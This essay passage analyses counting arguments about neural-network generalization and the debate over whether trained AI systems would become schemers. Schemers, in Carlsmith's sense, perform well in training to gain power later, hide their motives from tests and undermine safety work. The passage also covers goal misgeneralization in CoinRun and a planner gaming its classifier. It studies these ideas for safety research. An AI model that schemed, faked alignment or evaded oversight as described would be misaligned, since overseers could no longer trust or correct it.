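The gap narrowed at each step in five of the six combinations of network and dataset. In the deeper network on MNIST, it fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 with 300 images and then rose to 12.6 with 600. The rise may be chance, because the results of gradient descent varied by several points between runs. With 600 images, the gaps ranged from 5.4 to 13.5 points. In all six combinations, random sampling with 600 images did worse than gradient descent with 300.

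Full-batch gradient descent was more accurate than SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons, so the advantage of training over random sampling here comes mostly from following the gradient, not from the noise that small batches add.

### Why random solutions improve with more data

Random solutions get better with more data because, as in the analysis of guess and check, each training example removes a larger share of the inaccurate networks than of the accurate ones. If $g_0(Q)$ is the number of networks that classify a fraction $Q$ of all images correctly, then the average number that fit $n$ independently drawn training images is

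$$g_n(Q) = g_0(Q)\,Q^n.$$

Going from 300 to 600 images multiplies the number of networks with 75 percent accuracy by $0.75^{300}$ and the number with 70 percent accuracy by $0.70^{300}$. Both numbers fall, but the ratio of the first to the second grows about a billionfold, so the peak moves toward higher accuracy.

Pakman and colleagues also found that the peak narrowed as the training set grew, in every network and on both datasets, meaning that networks that fit more data have more similar test accuracies. The formula partly explains this, because the curve of $\log Q^n$ bends more strongly when $n$ is larger. Pakman and colleagues interpret the narrowing as a sign that the remaining volume is concentrated on a smaller set of functions.

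### Does the advantage of training fade?

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally diminishes with more data. The gap does shrink in percentage points, but it has to as both methods approach perfect accuracy. Suppose randomly sampled networks misclassify 40 percent of test images and trained networks 20 percent, and more data lowers these rates to 4 and 2 percent. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 2, but the trained networks still make half as many errors.

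The next table therefore compares the gaps with the ratio of error rates, calculated from the reported accuracies. A ratio of 2 means the typical random solution has twice the error rate of full-batch gradient descent.

| Dataset and network | Gap in points, 30 images | Gap in points, 600 images | Error ratio, 30 images | Error ratio, 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
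| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 12.6 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 11.9 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 9.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 11.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The ratio rose on MNIST and fell on Fashion-MNIST for all three networks, so by this measure the advantage of gradient descent grew only on MNIST. With SGD instead, the ratio on MNIST fell from 1.6 to 1.4 for the base network but rose from 1.6 to 1.8 for the wider one.

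How far typical solutions are above chance, which is 10 percent accuracy with ten classes, matters more for a counting argument. With 30 MNIST images, the base network's typical solution achieved 38 percent of gradient descent's improvement over chance. With 600 images, it achieved 83 percent. On Fashion-MNIST, the share rose from 44 to 86 percent. So volume accounts for more of the generalization as the training set grows, even though on MNIST, gradient descent also removes a growing share of the errors that random sampling would leave.

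### Dataset size cannot be the whole explanation

The number of training images can't explain why the two studies disagree about MNIST. Pakman and colleagues describe Yang and colleagues' experiments as having large training sets, but the latter's MNIST experiment used only 250 images. In that experiment, the typical network's test accuracy was 8 points higher than SGD's. In Pakman and colleagues' base network, trained on 300 images, the typical solution's accuracy was 16.6 points lower than gradient descent's and 11.7 points lower than SGD's.

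The size of the network might explain the difference. Yang and colleagues' network had 362 weights, or about 1.4 per training image, compared with about 250 per image in the base network. SGD may have had trouble training such a small network, since even the network's typical solutions, at 76 percent, were less accurate than the base network after gradient descent, at 83.2 percent. The advantage of typical solutions over SGD also shrank in wider networks, which is consistent with this explanation. But the ratio of weights to examples can't be the only factor, because the widest spiral network had about 4,000 weights per training point and its typical solutions did as well as Adam's.

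The two studies also define a fitting network differently. Pakman and colleagues include every network that classifies all the training images correctly, whatever its loss, as Peleg and Hein did. Yang and colleagues compare typical and trained networks with the same training loss. Matching the loss removes any advantage SGD gains by lowering it further, as do the loss bins in Chiang and colleagues' guess-and-check experiment. Ge Zhang counted the spiral networks by loss and by training accuracy, but compared only the count by loss with trained networks.

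Width and depth affected test accuracy differently across these studies. In Pakman and colleagues' networks, doubling the width raised the accuracy of typical solutions by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five of six cases and left it almost unchanged in the other. Adding a layer changed accuracy by −2.1 to +3.9 points. In Ge Zhang's spiral networks, more depth raised accuracy and more width lowered it. Pakman and colleagues think these differences depend on the particular networks and datasets.

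### Volume and simplicity

Pakman and colleagues argue that volume is either tautological or ill-defined as a basic explanation. They see the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of simplicity bias.

Suppose we keep the training images and the networks that fit them, but change the correct labels of the test images. Every network occupies the same volume as before, yet many that generalized well now generalize badly. If a good network is one that does well on the test set, the explanation is close to a tautology. We can't say which networks are good without specifying what data they will be given after training. Simplicity bias doesn't have this problem, because the probability that random weights compute a given function doesn't depend on test data.

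However, simplicity bias helps only if the correct labels follow a rule that the architecture makes probable. Measuring the density of states tests the bias and this assumption together, and the result was negative for the transformer trained on $x^3+xy^2+y$. So measuring volume is still useful for predicting what random sampling would find on a particular task.

### Binary weights and small datasets

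Most networks have continuous weights, and binary weights may exaggerate the advantage of training over typical solutions. *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (2015) analyzes single-layer networks with binary weights that have to fit random patterns. A small minority of the solutions lie in extremely dense clusters. Simple learning methods can reach these clusters, and the networks there generalize better than typical solutions. If the same happens in Pakman and colleagues' networks, part of gradient descent's lead comes from finding rare, dense regions. The 2015 analysis also extends to weights with more than two values and to deeper networks, so the effect may not be limited to binary weights.

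Madhow and Wang prove an error bound for random networks with continuous weights that fit the training data, and this bound also falls as the training set grows. They don't compare random networks with trained ones, so their theorem doesn't show whether the advantage of gradient descent shrinks.

Pakman and colleagues say they aimed to isolate basic geometric effects, not to model modern large-scale training. Their largest training set had 600 images, 1 percent of the MNIST training set, and models with more weights or more data took longer to converge. With those 600 images, typical solutions made about twice as many mistakes as solutions found by gradient descent. It is therefore unknown whether typical solutions would do as well as gradient descent on a full dataset or whether the gap would remain.

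## The counting argument for scheming and the reply from overfitting

Counting arguments matter to AI safety mainly because one is used to forecast the behavior of systems far more capable than the networks in these experiments. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether an advanced AI system might do well in training in order to gain power later. Much of his case for taking this possibility seriously rests on a counting argument. The best-known reply is that the same reasoning would have predicted overfitting.

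### Schemers and the alternatives

In Carlsmith's terms, a model plays the training game if it understands its training process and deliberately aims for a high reward on the episode. The reward is the feedback that training uses to adjust the weights, and the episode is the period over which training pushes the model to get results. A schemer plays the training game to get power later for itself or other AI systems.

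He compares schemers with three other kinds of model that could also do well. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during the episode:

- A training saint wants what training rewards, which is gold coins during the episode.
- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants the reward itself and collects coins to get it.
- A misgeneralized non-training-gamer wants something that closely tracks the coins, such as shiny round objects, and isn't thinking about training at all.
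- A schemer wants something beyond the episode, such as as many paperclips as possible in the long run, and collects coins because doing well now will help it gain power.

Non-schemers can be dangerous too. Carlsmith singles out schemers because they have the strongest reason to hide their motives from tests and to undermine safety work early.

A schemer must understand its situation, care about what happens after the episode, and expect that performing well in training will bring it power. The usual reason to expect this is goal-guarding: if training changes the goals of models that perform badly, a model might perform well to keep its goals as they are. Carlsmith isn't sure this would work, since training might keep changing a model's goals even while it performs well.

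### The strict and the hazy argument

In the strict counting argument, non-schemers need fairly specific goals to get high reward, while almost any goal that extends beyond the episode could lead a model to scheme, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue it. More possible schemers than non-schemers therefore do well in training, so we should expect SGD to select a schemer, other things equal.

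The strict argument is more careful than the older argument that AI systems will probably have bad goals because most possible goals are bad. Carlsmith compares the older argument to saying that nobody can build a car because most arrangements of car parts don't make one. The strict argument accounts for some of the builder's selection by counting only models that get high reward.

Even so, he doesn't endorse it. The inference works if SGD is equally likely to select each individual model, and he sees no good reason to assume this when the classes differ in ways that could matter to SGD. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each training step could halve the schemers' numerical advantage, 100 steps would cancel it, and a large training run might have over a million steps. But if schemers do equally well in training and nothing else about SGD disfavors them,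 the ratio stays the same however long training lasts.

Carlsmith is moved by a hazy counting argument. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so without a strong reason to think training will avoid them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of goals matters, but it doesn't translate directly into a probability. For example, a model might also play the training game because it wants its developers to get a pay raise, but he wouldn't give this much weight because so few goals would lead to it. He calls the argument "unprincipled and informal" and would like someone to break it into parts that can be analyzed separately.

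Overall, he estimates a probability of about 25 percent that a model does well in training in substantial part as a strategy for gaining power. The estimate is for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans, understands its situation, and was trained first to predict data and then on varied, long, real-world tasks, with human feedback as the reward. He says the number comes from his gut and not from a quantitative model.

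In *Summing up "Scheming AIs" (Section 5)*, Carlsmith finds that most other arguments for scheming rest on some version of the counting argument. One is that training might happen to give a model a long-term goal before the model understands its situation. Another is that once the model understands its situation, making it a schemer may be the smallest change that maximizes its reward. Both are more plausible if goals that lead to scheming are common. They also depend on the path training takes, so an objection to counting finished models doesn't fully answer them.

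### A parallel argument for overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope compare the strict counting argument for scheming with an argument about overfitting. Belrose later worked with Scherlis on local volume.

| Step | Scheming | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| The narrow class | Non-schemers need fairly specific goals to get high reward. | Networks that generalize must compute fairly specific functions. |
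| The wide class | Schemers can have a very wide range of goals. | Networks that overfit can do almost anything on new data. |
| The count | More schemers than non-schemers get high reward. | More networks overfit than generalize. |
| The conclusion | SGD will probably select a schemer. | SGD will probably select a network that overfits. |

They reject this form of argument because its conclusion about overfitting is false, even though they consider the premises about overfitting even stronger than those about scheming.

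Their main example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits, from work by Caballero and colleagues (2022). There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are

$$19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{430{,}100{,}828}$$

ways to assign an answer to every problem. The training set has 992 problems, which leaves about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions that fit it. Belrose and Pope say that the share of these with more than 50 percent test accuracy is too small for standard software to compute. Logarithms give a rough figure of one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$. Yet networks trained on this problem do generalize.

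Belrose and Pope also cite evidence that wider networks usually generalize better, although they can express more functions that fit the training data and fail elsewhere. This counts against uniform sampling of functions, but it doesn't show what SGD does instead. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, for instance, width helped SGD but not guess and check. To show that networks can represent bad solutions, Belrose and Pope cite the poisoned networks that Huang and colleagues built. They also cite Miller and colleagues for the claim that training performance is an excellent predictor of test performance. That work mainly compares accuracy on an ordinary test set with accuracy on data from a different source, so it is weaker support than the other experiments.

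Belrose and Pope object to the hazy argument in the same way. There also seem to be lots of ways for a network to overfit, so by the hazy argument people should have given substantial weight to overfitting, and many researchers did once expect it. Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is very low, perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

The parallel does show that the count alone can't establish the conclusion. But the strict argument includes the condition "other things equal", and overfitting fails that condition badly because random weights give simple functions far more often than complex ones. A defender can accept everything Belrose and Pope say about overfitting and still ask whether anything similar makes schemers less likely.

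### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give outcomes equal probability when we have no reason to favor any of them. It works for dice, but they point out that people design dice to land on each face equally often. If we applied it to the angles at which a die might come to rest, it would predict that dice often balance on a corner. If we divided the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't", it would give every event a probability of one half. They also mention Bertrand's paradox, which raises the same problem.

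In his published response, Carlsmith grants that the strict principle of indifference has many problems but says that Belrose and Pope offer no replacement. Suppose we know only that one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer. Most people would say that any particular resident has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the murderer, although nobody designed the town to make each resident equally likely to be one. A critic who rejects indifference altogether needs another way to justify this estimate, and that justification might also support assigning a substantial probability to schemers.

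### Whether networks have inner goals

Belrose and Pope also consider a way to rescue the argument, using the philosopher Michael Huemer's restriction of indifference to variables that explain the others. If an AI system's goal explains its behavior, we could spread our probability evenly over goals without doing the same for behaviors, and the comparison with overfitting would no longer hold.

Belrose and Pope reply that goals probably don't play this role. In the rescue, an AI system is an all-purpose planner with a separate slot that could hold any goal. They think training is unlikely to produce such a system, because a planner that could pursue any goal must keep a great deal of information that its actual task doesn't require. On their view, a network learns many habits for different situations, and people attribute goals to it to summarize the resulting behavior.

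Belrose and Pope argue that even an explicit internal objective might not determine what a system pursues. In their example, a hospital planner uses a language model to propose many treatment plans and a classifier to pick the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough proposals, they expect the planner to find plans that the classifier wrongly rates as safe, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room without operating. They don't expect it to hack the server to improve its score, because the classifier learned from ordinary medical plans and nothing in that training would lead it to rate hacking highly. This planner only chooses among finished proposals. A system that builds its own plans step by step and checks their consequences might behave differently, although they think the same basic dynamics would apply.

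Carlsmith answers that explicit goals explain some human behavior. A person buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York and see that the ticket will get them there. If AI systems plan in this way, they have goals in a fairly strong sense. But he agrees that scheming becomes a much stranger hypothesis if "goals" only loosely describes their behavior. His 25 percent estimate for scheming assumes a coherently goal-directed model, so doubts about inner goals mostly lower the chance that the estimate applies.

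### What one failed count should teach

Carlsmith's main response is to doubt that we should learn much from the failed prediction of overfitting. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and we know nothing about his tastes. A Chinese restaurant seems a good guess. We then learn that last week Bob chose among 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and played golf. Counting the options would have led us to guess wrong about last week, but Carlsmith doubts that this should change our guess about the restaurant much.

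The size of the change depends on what we thought before. Suppose we gave equal weight to the idea that Bob picks a venue at random and the idea that he picks a type of venue at random. The probability that he went to a Chinese restaurant is 1,000/1,101, or 91 percent, under the first idea and one third under the second, so our overall estimate is 62 percent. Golf was more likely under the second idea (33 percent compared with 9 percent), so if Bob chooses restaurants in the same way as other outings, learning about the golf lowers the estimate to 46 percent.

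So one failure can matter more than Carlsmith suggests. But more failures of this kind would only bring the estimate closer to one third. To go much lower, we would need evidence that Bob dislikes Chinese food. In the same way, the failure of counts in general can't take the probability of scheming down to 0.1 percent unless something about SGD disfavors schemers.

Carlsmith says that evidence of this second kind would interest him much more than the philosophy of indifference, and that it could quickly outweigh any count. But the evidence has to show that SGD prefers some property that schemers lack. A preference for similar behavior in training and testing might not be enough, since a schemer pursues the same goal in both. Simplicity is another candidate, but schemers might have simpler goals.

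Belrose and Pope briefly offer some evidence about which solutions SGD tends to find. Deep networks behave partly like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to learn. Networks also tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior completely when it notices a real chance to escape. Both are general tendencies, and training on tasks that require long reasoning or close attention to small cues could overcome them.

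### Counting programs instead of functions

The researcher Evan Hubinger gave a different reply in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, saying that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. He argued that simple functions have more implementations than complex ones, so a count of implementations never predicted overfitting.

Suppose a program is a file of exactly 1,000 bits, and the training data are points on a straight line. If the code for the line takes 100 bits, the other 900 can contain anything, such as comments that the computer ignores, so $2^{900}$ files compute the line. A program that memorizes the points might need 500 bits for its code and the stored answers, which leaves 500 bits to determine what it does elsewhere. At most $2^{500}$ files do this, however many different functions they compute. If every file counts equally, the files that compute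 the line outnumber the ones that memorize by a factor of at least $2^{400}$. The idle units in the 7-bit network have the same effect as the ignored bits.

In a later discussion under the essay, Steven Byrnes argued that counting and simplicity are therefore two ways of making the same argument. Many more programs begin "The goal is" followed by any word than begin "The goal is helpfulness". Equivalently, a program whose goal is whatever happens to be in memory needs a shorter specification than one that names a particular goal.

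We can put this in a formula. Suppose that non-schemers need one particular goal, which takes $g$ bits to specify, and that schemers need $s$ additional bits for the reasoning involved in scheming. Let $q$ be the share of random goals that would lead a model with this reasoning to scheme. Then

$$\frac{\text{number of schemers}}{\text{number of non-schemers}} = q\,2^{\,g-s}.$$

If $g = 20$, $s = 15$ and $q = 1/2$, schemers outnumber non-schemers by 16 to 1. If scheming takes 25 bits instead of 15, non-schemers outnumber schemers by 64 to 1. Switching from functions to programs removes the false prediction about overfitting, but it doesn't determine which of these cases is realistic.

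Byrnes thinks $s$ should be small. He accepts that a count gives some evidence against networks being able to plan and deceive, but forecasts about powerful AI assume that training has already produced this ability. Using it still takes computation, because a schemer must track both the truth and its cover story. Byrnes regards this as real but possibly tiny evidence against scheming. Carlsmith suspects $g$ is small too. Schemers and non-schemers both need detailed concepts of honesty, reward and human values, so a simpler goal saves only the bits needed to point at one of these concepts. He guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning substantially outweighs this saving.

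Belrose and Pope object to simplicity arguments because description length depends on the language. If the language gives short descriptions to likely models, calling schemers "simple" is only another way of calling them likely. The formula has the same problem, because $g$ and $s$ have no definite values until we specify what kind of program we are counting.

### Turner's essay

Alex Turner's *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* appeared a week after Belrose and Pope's essay and draws on an earlier draft of it. Turner puts less emphasis than they do on the principle of indifference and more on the choice of what to count. He says a sound version of the argument would have to estimate how much of parameter space leads to scheming and how much does not, accounting for the many parameter settings that compute the same function. He considers this far better than counting functions, because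 he notes some evidence that a function's volume in parameter space approximates the chance that SGD finds it.

Turner doubts that anyone has made such an estimate. Hubinger had agreed that counting functions fails, but said his own arguments had always been about parameter settings or programs. Turner replies that Hubinger also admits nobody understands parameter space well enough to count in it. For programs, Hubinger had used the Solomonoff prior, a theoretical rule that gives shorter programs exponentially more probability. Turner considers this prior irrelevant to neural networks.

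He concludes that the counting argument provides roughly no evidence for scheming, but he isn't arguing that alignment is easy. His claim covers models trained to predict text and then adjusted lightly with human feedback, not systems deliberately trained to act autonomously. He still worries about misuse and about people turning models into agents.

### Was overfitting avoided by effort?

Another reply is that early networks often trained badly, and researchers spent decades finding methods that work. The success of modern networks might therefore show only that people can solve a problem after running into it many times. Nobody has had comparable practice with scheming, and a schemer that hides its motives would give developers less to learn from.

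The experiments only partly support this reply. Networks still generalized when Zhang, Bengio and colleagues removed weight decay and data augmentation, and random sampling, which uses no training method, does far better than a count of functions predicts. But good results depend on choices people made by trial and error, such as the scale of the starting weights in Peleg and Hein's experiment.

One can also accept most of Belrose and Pope's criticism without accepting their 0.1 percent estimate. On this view, the strict argument fails because it assumes that all goals are equally likely, but the hazy argument is still weak evidence. Being 99.9 percent confident that models won't scheme would require knowing much more about how future systems will work. There may also be reasons to expect scheming that don't depend on counting. For example, human feedback can accidentally reward deception,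 and a model trained this way might learn to deceive people to gain power. But a model that lies only because training rewarded lying is not a schemer in Carlsmith's sense, which requires that the model aim to gain power later.

### Restatements from 2025 and 2026

More recent work treats the count as one consideration among several. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) examines which motivations would lead an AI to behave in ways that let those motivations survive training and influence the deployed system. Three kinds of AI do equally well in its basic model. Fitness-seekers want reward, or something else closely tied to being selected. Schemers want to be selected because it would help them achieve some other goal. AIs of the third kind have a mixture of narrower motives that together produce the rewarded behavior.

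Since all three kinds can do equally well, other influences have to decide between them. The post lists several, which it calls implicit priors. Counting favors schemers over fitness-seekers, because many long-term goals lead to scheming. Speed may favor fitness-seekers, which don't have to work out why being selected serves a distant goal, and may favor the mixture of narrow motives even more. Imitation of human text also matters, and current models often stay close to what they learned from it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) keeps the same three kinds.

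A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* objected that counting arguments are invalid unless they are grounded in the prior of neural networks. The post says only that schemers are more numerous "in some sense" and refers readers to Carlsmith for details.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges extends the criticism to the claim that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone because so few possible minds care about human welfare. Gyges compares this to the creationist argument that proteins are too improbable to have evolved. Evolution makes new proteins by modifying existing ones. For example, the proteins for seeing red and green are about 96 percent alike, so one can evolve from the other in small steps. AI developers likewise start from existing systems and human data instead of drawing minds at random.

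This is a strong objection to any argument that treats training as a random draw from all possible minds. It is less effective against Carlsmith's argument, which counts only models that already do well in training. Small steps explain how a search can find a model that works, but a schemer that gets high reward also works by the measure training uses.

In the later discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one participant, who had been persuaded by parts of the essay, cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with a video game in which a coin always lay at the right edge of the level. The system learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this, although countless strange rules would also have fit those episodes. Byrnes replied that such a system is far too simple to scheme. A schemer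 would give the right answers in every episode whatever its goal, so more varied episodes would not rule out its goal in the same way. He added that counting arguments provide negligible evidence for AI doom if scheming is unrealistic for other reasons.

### The measure in dispute

The two sides partly agree. Carlsmith notes that his "count" is a loose stand-in for a measure over possible goals, and he doesn't rely on the strict argument. Hubinger and Turner both reject counts of functions. In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, a defender of counting also accepted that the argument always needs a measure, but held that most goals are misaligned under every measure that seems reasonable. The participant who had cited the coin experiment asked why the same reasoning doesn't rule out image classifiers and helpful chatbots, which also had to generalize as people wanted.

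Both sides accept that a count without a measure is weak evidence. They disagree about the measure, particularly about how much probability real training gives to schemers compared with other models that perform equally well.

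## Whether the evidence on overfitting carries over to schemers

The overfitted networks in the experiments do badly on new examples from the same source as their training data, so a test set is enough to identify them. A schemer passes such tests by definition, and may differ from a non-schemer only in situations that neither the training data nor the test set contains. It is therefore unclear how much we can infer about the volumes of schemers from the volumes of overfitted networks.

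### Why more data may not remove schemers

In Buzaglo and colleagues' analysis of guess and check, more training data make a bad function less likely to survive because each example has some chance of ruling it out. A function that is wrong on 5 percent of inputs has a probability of about $10^{-33}$ of fitting 1,480 random examples. A schemer that performs well in every training episode has an error rate of zero in this sense, so more data of the same kind can't reduce its volume relative to a non-schemer's.

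A less careful schemer might misbehave in the few episodes that look like a real chance to gain power. Suppose training penalizes this misbehavior. If one episode in 10,000 looks like such a chance, the probability that a million episodes include no such episodes is about $e^{-100}$. If only one in 10 million does, the probability is about 90 percent. How well training protects against this kind of schemer depends on how often it includes situations in which the schemer would act differently from a non-schemer.

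Schemers may not share the small volume of poisoned networks either. A poisoned network has to store many wrong answers, but a schemer could follow a short rule, such as performing well until it has a good chance of gaining power. If a model already understands its situation, following this rule might take little extra precision. Also, not all bad solutions have small volumes, as Fan and colleagues' networks trained on 60 images show.

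The preference for simple functions should still apply to schemers, because it comes from the architecture. This preference makes schemers less likely if their functions are more complex than those of non-schemers that do equally well, but how much less likely depends on the difference in complexity.

### The odds that follow from volume

Suppose that training picks weights with probability proportional to $\rho(\theta)e^{-L(\theta)}$, as in the strong volume hypothesis. If all the schemers have training loss $L_s$ and all the non-schemers have training loss $L_n$, then

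$$\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{non-schemer})} = \frac{V_s}{V_n}\,e^{-(L_s-L_n)},$$

where $V_s$ and $V_n$ are the total volumes of the two kinds, weighted by the starting distribution. If the losses are equal, the odds are simply the ratio of the volumes. None of the experiments on overfitting measured this ratio for schemers.

Suppose there is one kind of non-schemer, while a schemer could have any of $2^{20}$ goals, or about a million. If the non-schemer does its task without storing a separate goal, each schemer might need 20 extra bits to specify its goal. Each kind of schemer would then have $2^{-20}$ of the non-schemer's volume, so all the schemers together would have the same volume as the non-schemer. The same would be true with $2^{30}$ goals that take 30 bits each, so adding goals this way would not increase the schemers' total volume.

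Now suppose the network already represents all these goals, because it had to learn about them for other reasons. The non-schemer also has to pick out one of them, and a schemer needs only 5 bits more. Each kind of schemer then has 1/32 of the non-schemer's volume, so the million or so ($2^{20}$) kinds together have $2^{15}$, or 32,768, times the non-schemer's volume. Picking one goal out of $2^{20}$ takes about 20 bits, so these numbers are consistent only if picking out the non-schemer's own goal takes at least 15 bits.

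If each schemer takes $b$ extra bits, the odds in favor of schemers are $2^{20-b}$ to 1. At 40 bits, the odds are about a million to one against them. Nobody has measured $b$ for any real system.

The number of goals matters only if $b$ is fairly small. The gap of 10,000 orders of magnitude between Huang and colleagues' good and poisoned networks corresponds to about 33,000 bits. If $b$ were just 1 percent of that, a million possible goals would make almost no difference. But if Byrnes is right that the extra reasoning is a small burden, the number of goals could determine the outcome.

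Current methods couldn't directly measure a 20-bit difference in volume. In a network the size of Pythia 31M, that difference corresponds to a neighborhood about 0.00005 percent narrower in every direction, and Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for that model is far too rough to detect it.

### A small difference in loss

Slight differences in loss could matter as much as the number of goals. In the formula, $L$ is the total loss over all the training data, so a tiny extra loss on each example adds up. With a million examples, an extra loss of about 0.00001 nats per example is enough to cancel the schemers' advantage of 32,768 to 1.

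Suppose a non-schemer assigns a probability of 0.9 to the right answer on each example, and a schemer assigns 0.89998. The schemer's total loss is then about 22 nats higher, which turns odds of 32,768 to 1 in favor of schemers into about 137,000 to 1 against them.

A schemer could incur a penalty if it uses part of its limited computation to decide when to misbehave. But a schemer that deliberately aims for high reward might also get slightly more of it than a model whose goal only roughly matches what training rewards. An advantage of 22 nats would multiply the odds in the schemer's favor by several billion.

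Real training is unlikely to be this precise. SGD estimates the loss from small batches and stops after a limited time, and Peleg and Hein found that it is much more likely to reach some perfect fits than others. The training method may also weaken the effect of volume. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that adaptive methods such as Adam partly undo the architecture's bias toward simple functions, which could explain why these methods often generalize worse than SGD. Developers usually train large language models with adaptive methods, so volume may be a poorer guide to them than to small image classifiers.

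### An agent that learned to go right

The video game experiment that came up in the debate over counting arguments is a closer analogy to scheming than overfitting is, because the trained system does well on ordinary tests and still pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels. The player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Collecting the coin ends the level and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game.

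During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behavior. The agent learned to finish these levels reliably. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. In another test, they let the agent pass through the wall at the end. It kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, which suggests that it hadn't learned to seek the wall either.

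The agent sometimes collected a moved coin, apparently by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59 percent of levels, compared with 56 percent for a baseline agent. The small difference may be because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues think agents learn such substitutes because the substitutes are easier to learn than the intended goal. A substitute can depend on simpler features or give more frequent feedback. In another of their games, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. After training on levels with few keys, it went out of its way to collect all the keys on levels with more keys than it could use.

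This is evidence that training does not pick goals at random from all those that fit. A random choice should give different results in different training runs, but Langosco and colleagues report that the agent behaved consistently across random seeds. Its goal was wrong, but simple and predictable.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels largely corrected this. The agent went for the coin far more often, and more randomization helped further. Two percent of 100,000 training levels is 2,000. If going right misses the coin in about 40 percent of those, as it did in *CoinRun*, about 800 levels give no reward for the wrong goal.

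The correction can also extend beyond the new examples. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to find coins anywhere in the level. But a little variety wasn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agent kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

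As Byrnes argued, more varied episodes wouldn't correct a schemer in the same way. Training would need episodes in which the schemer expects to gain more by pursuing its own goal than by performing well, and the schemer would have to mistake them for real opportunities. So CoinRun is evidence that training favors easily learned goals, but not that more varied data would remove a goal once a model is hiding it. Early training might still prevent scheming by giving a model a suitable goal before it is able to scheme.

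### Starting from a pretrained language model

To make an advanced assistant, developers first train a language model from random weights to predict large amounts of text, and then adjust it with examples, human feedback or rewards for completing tasks. This later training starts from the pretrained weights, so the relevant prior is closer to a distribution over small changes to those weights than to the distribution of random starting weights.

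The change of prior can make a great difference to guess and check. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random Gaussian noise to every weight of pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They define the solution density as

$$\delta(m) = P\bigl[s(\theta+\varepsilon) \ge s(\theta)+m\bigr],$$

where $\theta$ is the pretrained setting of the weights, $\varepsilon$ is the noise, with a standard deviation of 0.005 per weight, and $s$ is the score on a task. It is the probability that a random change improves the score by at least $m$. The density rose steadily with model size. On some tasks, most of the random changes improved accuracy.

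Gan and Isola built a training method on this result. It tries up to 5,000 random changes, keeps the 50 that do best on a small set of examples, and combines the resulting models' answers by vote. With equal computation for training, it mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods, although the models trained with those methods answered each question only once. The method achieved almost nothing when it started from random weights, and it also failed on a very small pretrained model.

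They reproduced the effect in a toy problem, where a small network learned to continue curves such as sine waves and straight lines. Without pretraining, small random changes to the weights had almost no effect on the network's predictions. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, the same sort of changes produced many different continuations, some of which fit a new straight line well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already predicted lines almost perfectly, so random changes couldn't improve it. The predictions produced by weights near the pretrained ones thus depend on the pretraining data.

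The improvements are partly superficial. For a model with 3 billion weights, the method reached 86.7 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Of this, 19.0 points came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from problems it had answered incorrectly.

### Are there really many experts nearby?

Gan and Isola infer that the pretrained weights of a large model lie among those of many specialists for different tasks. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, found that the gains don't require this explanation. They left the weights unchanged and made each candidate by adding random numbers to the model's output scores for each token. Each candidate kept the same random numbers for every question, so it was always slightly more likely to produce some tokens. They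 then selected the best 50 candidates and let them vote, as before.

The table gives accuracies for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7 billion weights. In Countdown, the model must write an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. The last two tasks are harder mathematics problems. The last column gives the accuracy of the unchanged model when it randomly samples several answers to each problem and a vote decides between them.

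| Task | Original model | Random changes to weights | Random changes to outputs | Repeated answers and a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
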